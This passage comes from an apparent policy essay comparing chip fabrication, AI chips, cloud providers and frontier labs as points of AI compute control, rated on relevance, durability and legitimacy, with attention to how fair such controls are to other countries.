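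| Act in advance only where it is justified | Prevent catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for afterward | Governments can stretch the meaning of "national security" |
| Review the rules at least once a year | Stop controlling chips that anyone can buy | The agency needs enough expert staff |
| Protect people through law and procedure | Limit what regulators can ask for, and allow public comment and appeals to a court | Governments can act first and consult later |

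Nuclear inspectors set a precedent for protecting secrets by developing "information barriers", which can confirm that a warhead complies with an agreement without revealing its design. The last weakness has already appeared in the American remote-access rule, which took effect two months before the deadline for comments on it.

The safeguards protect people less if they live outside the country that makes the rules. A Malaysian data center owner can send comments to Washington but can't vote there. Gupta and Reddie argue that controls based on compute sort countries by wealth and alliances instead of by evidence of danger. A university in a poor country may have to rent AI services from abroad because it can't get chips, while local police import surveillance software that needs few chips and faces no comparable control. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones.

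Their proposal only partly solves this. They want independent researchers and civil society to help run tests for dangerous abilities, but would place those tests with two American institutions. Foreign users might get better reasons for a refusal, but the United States would still make the decision.

### Would other criteria change the ranking?

These objections suggest three more criteria. Relevance is how closely the thing a government controls is connected to the harm it wants to prevent. Durability is how long control lasts before people find a substitute. Legitimacy is whether the people affected, including those in other countries, have good reason to accept the control. The ratings below are rough, and the critics might disagree with some of them.

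| | Fabrication | AI chips | Cloud providers | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Durability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Legitimacy | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Labs benefit most, because they are the only stage where someone can test a model for a particular danger and change how it behaves. They are also few and rich, and most of the leading American ones answer to the government that would regulate them. Their durability is low mainly because model weights are published or stolen.

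Fabrication is the most durable stage, since a country may need a decade or more to replace the best machines. But regulators can learn almost nothing from a wafer about the purpose of a future model. Cloud providers are a little closer to the harm because they can distinguish some kinds of work. Their legitimacy rating would fall to low if governments demanded records about ordinary customers as well as the largest ones.

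An AI chip's specifications don't reveal whether its owner is dangerous, and export rules can burden whole countries because some of their companies broke the law. Chip controls are easier to justify as a way to slow a rival's overall progress than as a way to stop a particular misuse.

The order therefore depends on the purpose. A government that wants to limit a rival country's total computing power for several years would still start with fabrication. One that wants to know whether a new model can help make a biological weapon would start with the lab, despite its low detectability, and would need a legal right to inspect it.
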